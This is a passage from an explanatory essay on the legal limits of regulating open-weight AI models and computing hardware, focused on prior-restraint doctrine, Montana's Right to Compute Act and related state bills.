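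1. The censor can hold up publication only for a short, fixed time.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor has to go to court to stop publication, and has to prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed because officials had ninety days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but referred applications had no time limit, and no court could review the result.

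MacCarthy proposes that the government review open-weight models and ban those that fail. This could meet all three requirements if Congress wrote the law carefully. The third would be the hardest to meet, because officials would have to persuade a judge that a model was dangerous before it had hurt anybody. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme with proper safeguards. They are more worried that government procedures are too slow to keep up with AI.

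They think a law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend in court. Courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep dangerous models off home computers by stopping researchers from publishing more efficient methods. American law may protect a paper describing how to build a model more strongly than it protects the model itself.

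An export rule covering model weights might have given the courts a chance to settle some of this. The Biden administration planned to add weights to the list of goods that need an export licence, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any government restriction on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not a program counts as speech, because the legislators based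 the right on property as well as expression.

The act defines computational resources so broadly that they include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act lists four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
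- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping nuisances that data centres cause, as the common law defines them

The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could add the prevention of a pandemic or a serious cyber-attack. The act also doesn't change patent, copyright or trade secret law.

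The rule on critical infrastructure is mild. An organisation that lets an AI system control such a facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, but it can do this after switching the system on. An earlier title of the bill referred to "shutdown capabilities", which the legislature replaced with the policy. Lee and Castro's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* reports that operators must also ensure humans can take control in an emergency, but the enacted text contains no such duty.

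The act has three large gaps for somebody who wants to run a model at home. It restrains only governments, so Apple can still decide which apps an iPhone will run. It also leaves copyright law unchanged, including the federal ban on breaking digital locks. Finally, it doesn't bind Congress. The act disclaims any effect on federal law, and a state couldn't override a federal ban anyway.

The third gap is that Montana's legislature can't stop a later one from passing a law that conflicts with the act, and judges would usually follow the newer law. A person could still argue that the state constitution contains a right to compute, as the legislators declared, but the courts would have to agree. The act is therefore most useful against cities, counties and state agencies.

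### Three measures under the act

Suppose a Montana city made it an offence to possess a popular open-weight model. The city might argue that the act protects only lawful purposes and that having the model is no longer lawful. But that reading would exempt every such ban from the act, so a judge would more likely ask what the owner used the model for. The city would then have to prove that the ban was necessary. The laboratory trial that found no clear benefit from AI for novices attempting virus-making tasks would be poor evidence of that, and the owner could point to less restrictive measures such as screening DNA orders. The city could much more easily justify banning a model trained specifically to produce abuse images.

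A chip registry would probably do better. If the state only recorded who bought large numbers of data-centre chips, it might not be restricting ownership or use, in which case the act wouldn't apply. The act would apply if buyers needed permission, because it covers permits and conditions. The state would then have to show why it needed to approve purchases rather than just record them.

The First Amendment would be a weaker obstacle to a registry. In *Bernstein*, the judges contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits. A newspaper that wants to build a printing plant can't usually challenge such a law as censorship. A rule about chips looks more like a building permit. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and a registry that applied only to people who ran chatbots would invite the same objection.

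Mandatory blocking software would be the hardest to defend. If the state required every computer sold there to block a list of forbidden models, it would restrict all owners, including the great majority who had never wanted a forbidden model, and the software would block some harmless programs by mistake. The state would also have to explain why it couldn't act against the websites that supplied the models, or prosecute people who misused them. The same test would apply to an agency rule requiring the kind of blocking that New York plans for 3D printers.

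So under the act, a lock on everybody's machine would be the hardest of these measures to justify and a count of chips the easiest, which roughly matches Doctorow's argument. But Congress could still adopt any of the three, and a Montanan who objected would have to rely on the federal Constitution.

### Other states

New Hampshire considered a stronger protection, a constitutional amendment providing that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". It listed no exceptions, and a later legislature couldn't have repealed it by an ordinary vote. The state's House of Representatives rejected it by a voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026).

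A separate bill, HB 1124, was closer to Montana's act but also relied on the right to privacy in the state constitution (NH Liberty, *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes*, 2026). That would have suited people who run models at home better than a right based on property and expression alone. The bill reached the Senate in March (BillTrack50, 2026), but then went to "interim study" and didn't become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026).

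These bills take their wording from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts laws for conservative state legislators to introduce. Montana's act is nearly identical to the model, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Around the start of 2026, Gizmodo reported that Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills. An Idaho bill, which had failed in committee, would have gone further than Montana's act in one respect, by stopping state and local governments from making laws that disrupt the development, training or use of AI.

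### Whose right is it?

Critics argued in Gizmodo that a law making computing harder to regulate helps large companies more than it helps someone with a laptop. These companies are building data centres across the country, often against local opposition over noise, water and electricity bills. Montana's act gives this objection some support, because it doesn't distinguish between one computer and a building full of them, and its definition of computational resources includes "infrastructure". The act does allow governments to deal with nuisances from data centres, which would probably cover loud cooling fans. A county that wanted to limit a data centre because it might raise electricity bills would have a harder argument.

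Supporters reply that the right belongs to everybody. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that citizens shouldn't have to convince officials that a technology is lawful, and that governments should act against illegal conduct rather than against the tool. ALEC also told New Hampshire's legislators that reporting and compliance rules are hardest on small and medium-sized businesses. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) defends the bill on grounds of free expression and privacy, and says it would protect private use of everything "from basic software to advanced AI". NetChoice is a trade association whose members include some of the largest technology companies.

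These arguments support a right for individuals but not for data centres. Legislators could easily separate the two by protecting only individuals, as New Hampshire's amendment did, or only computers below a certain capacity. The draft treaty already sets a capacity threshold by exempting anyone with up to 16 H100s. A law limited in either way would block mandatory software on home computers while leaving governments free to inspect data centres. It would also better show whether its sponsors were mainly concerned about people using their own computers.
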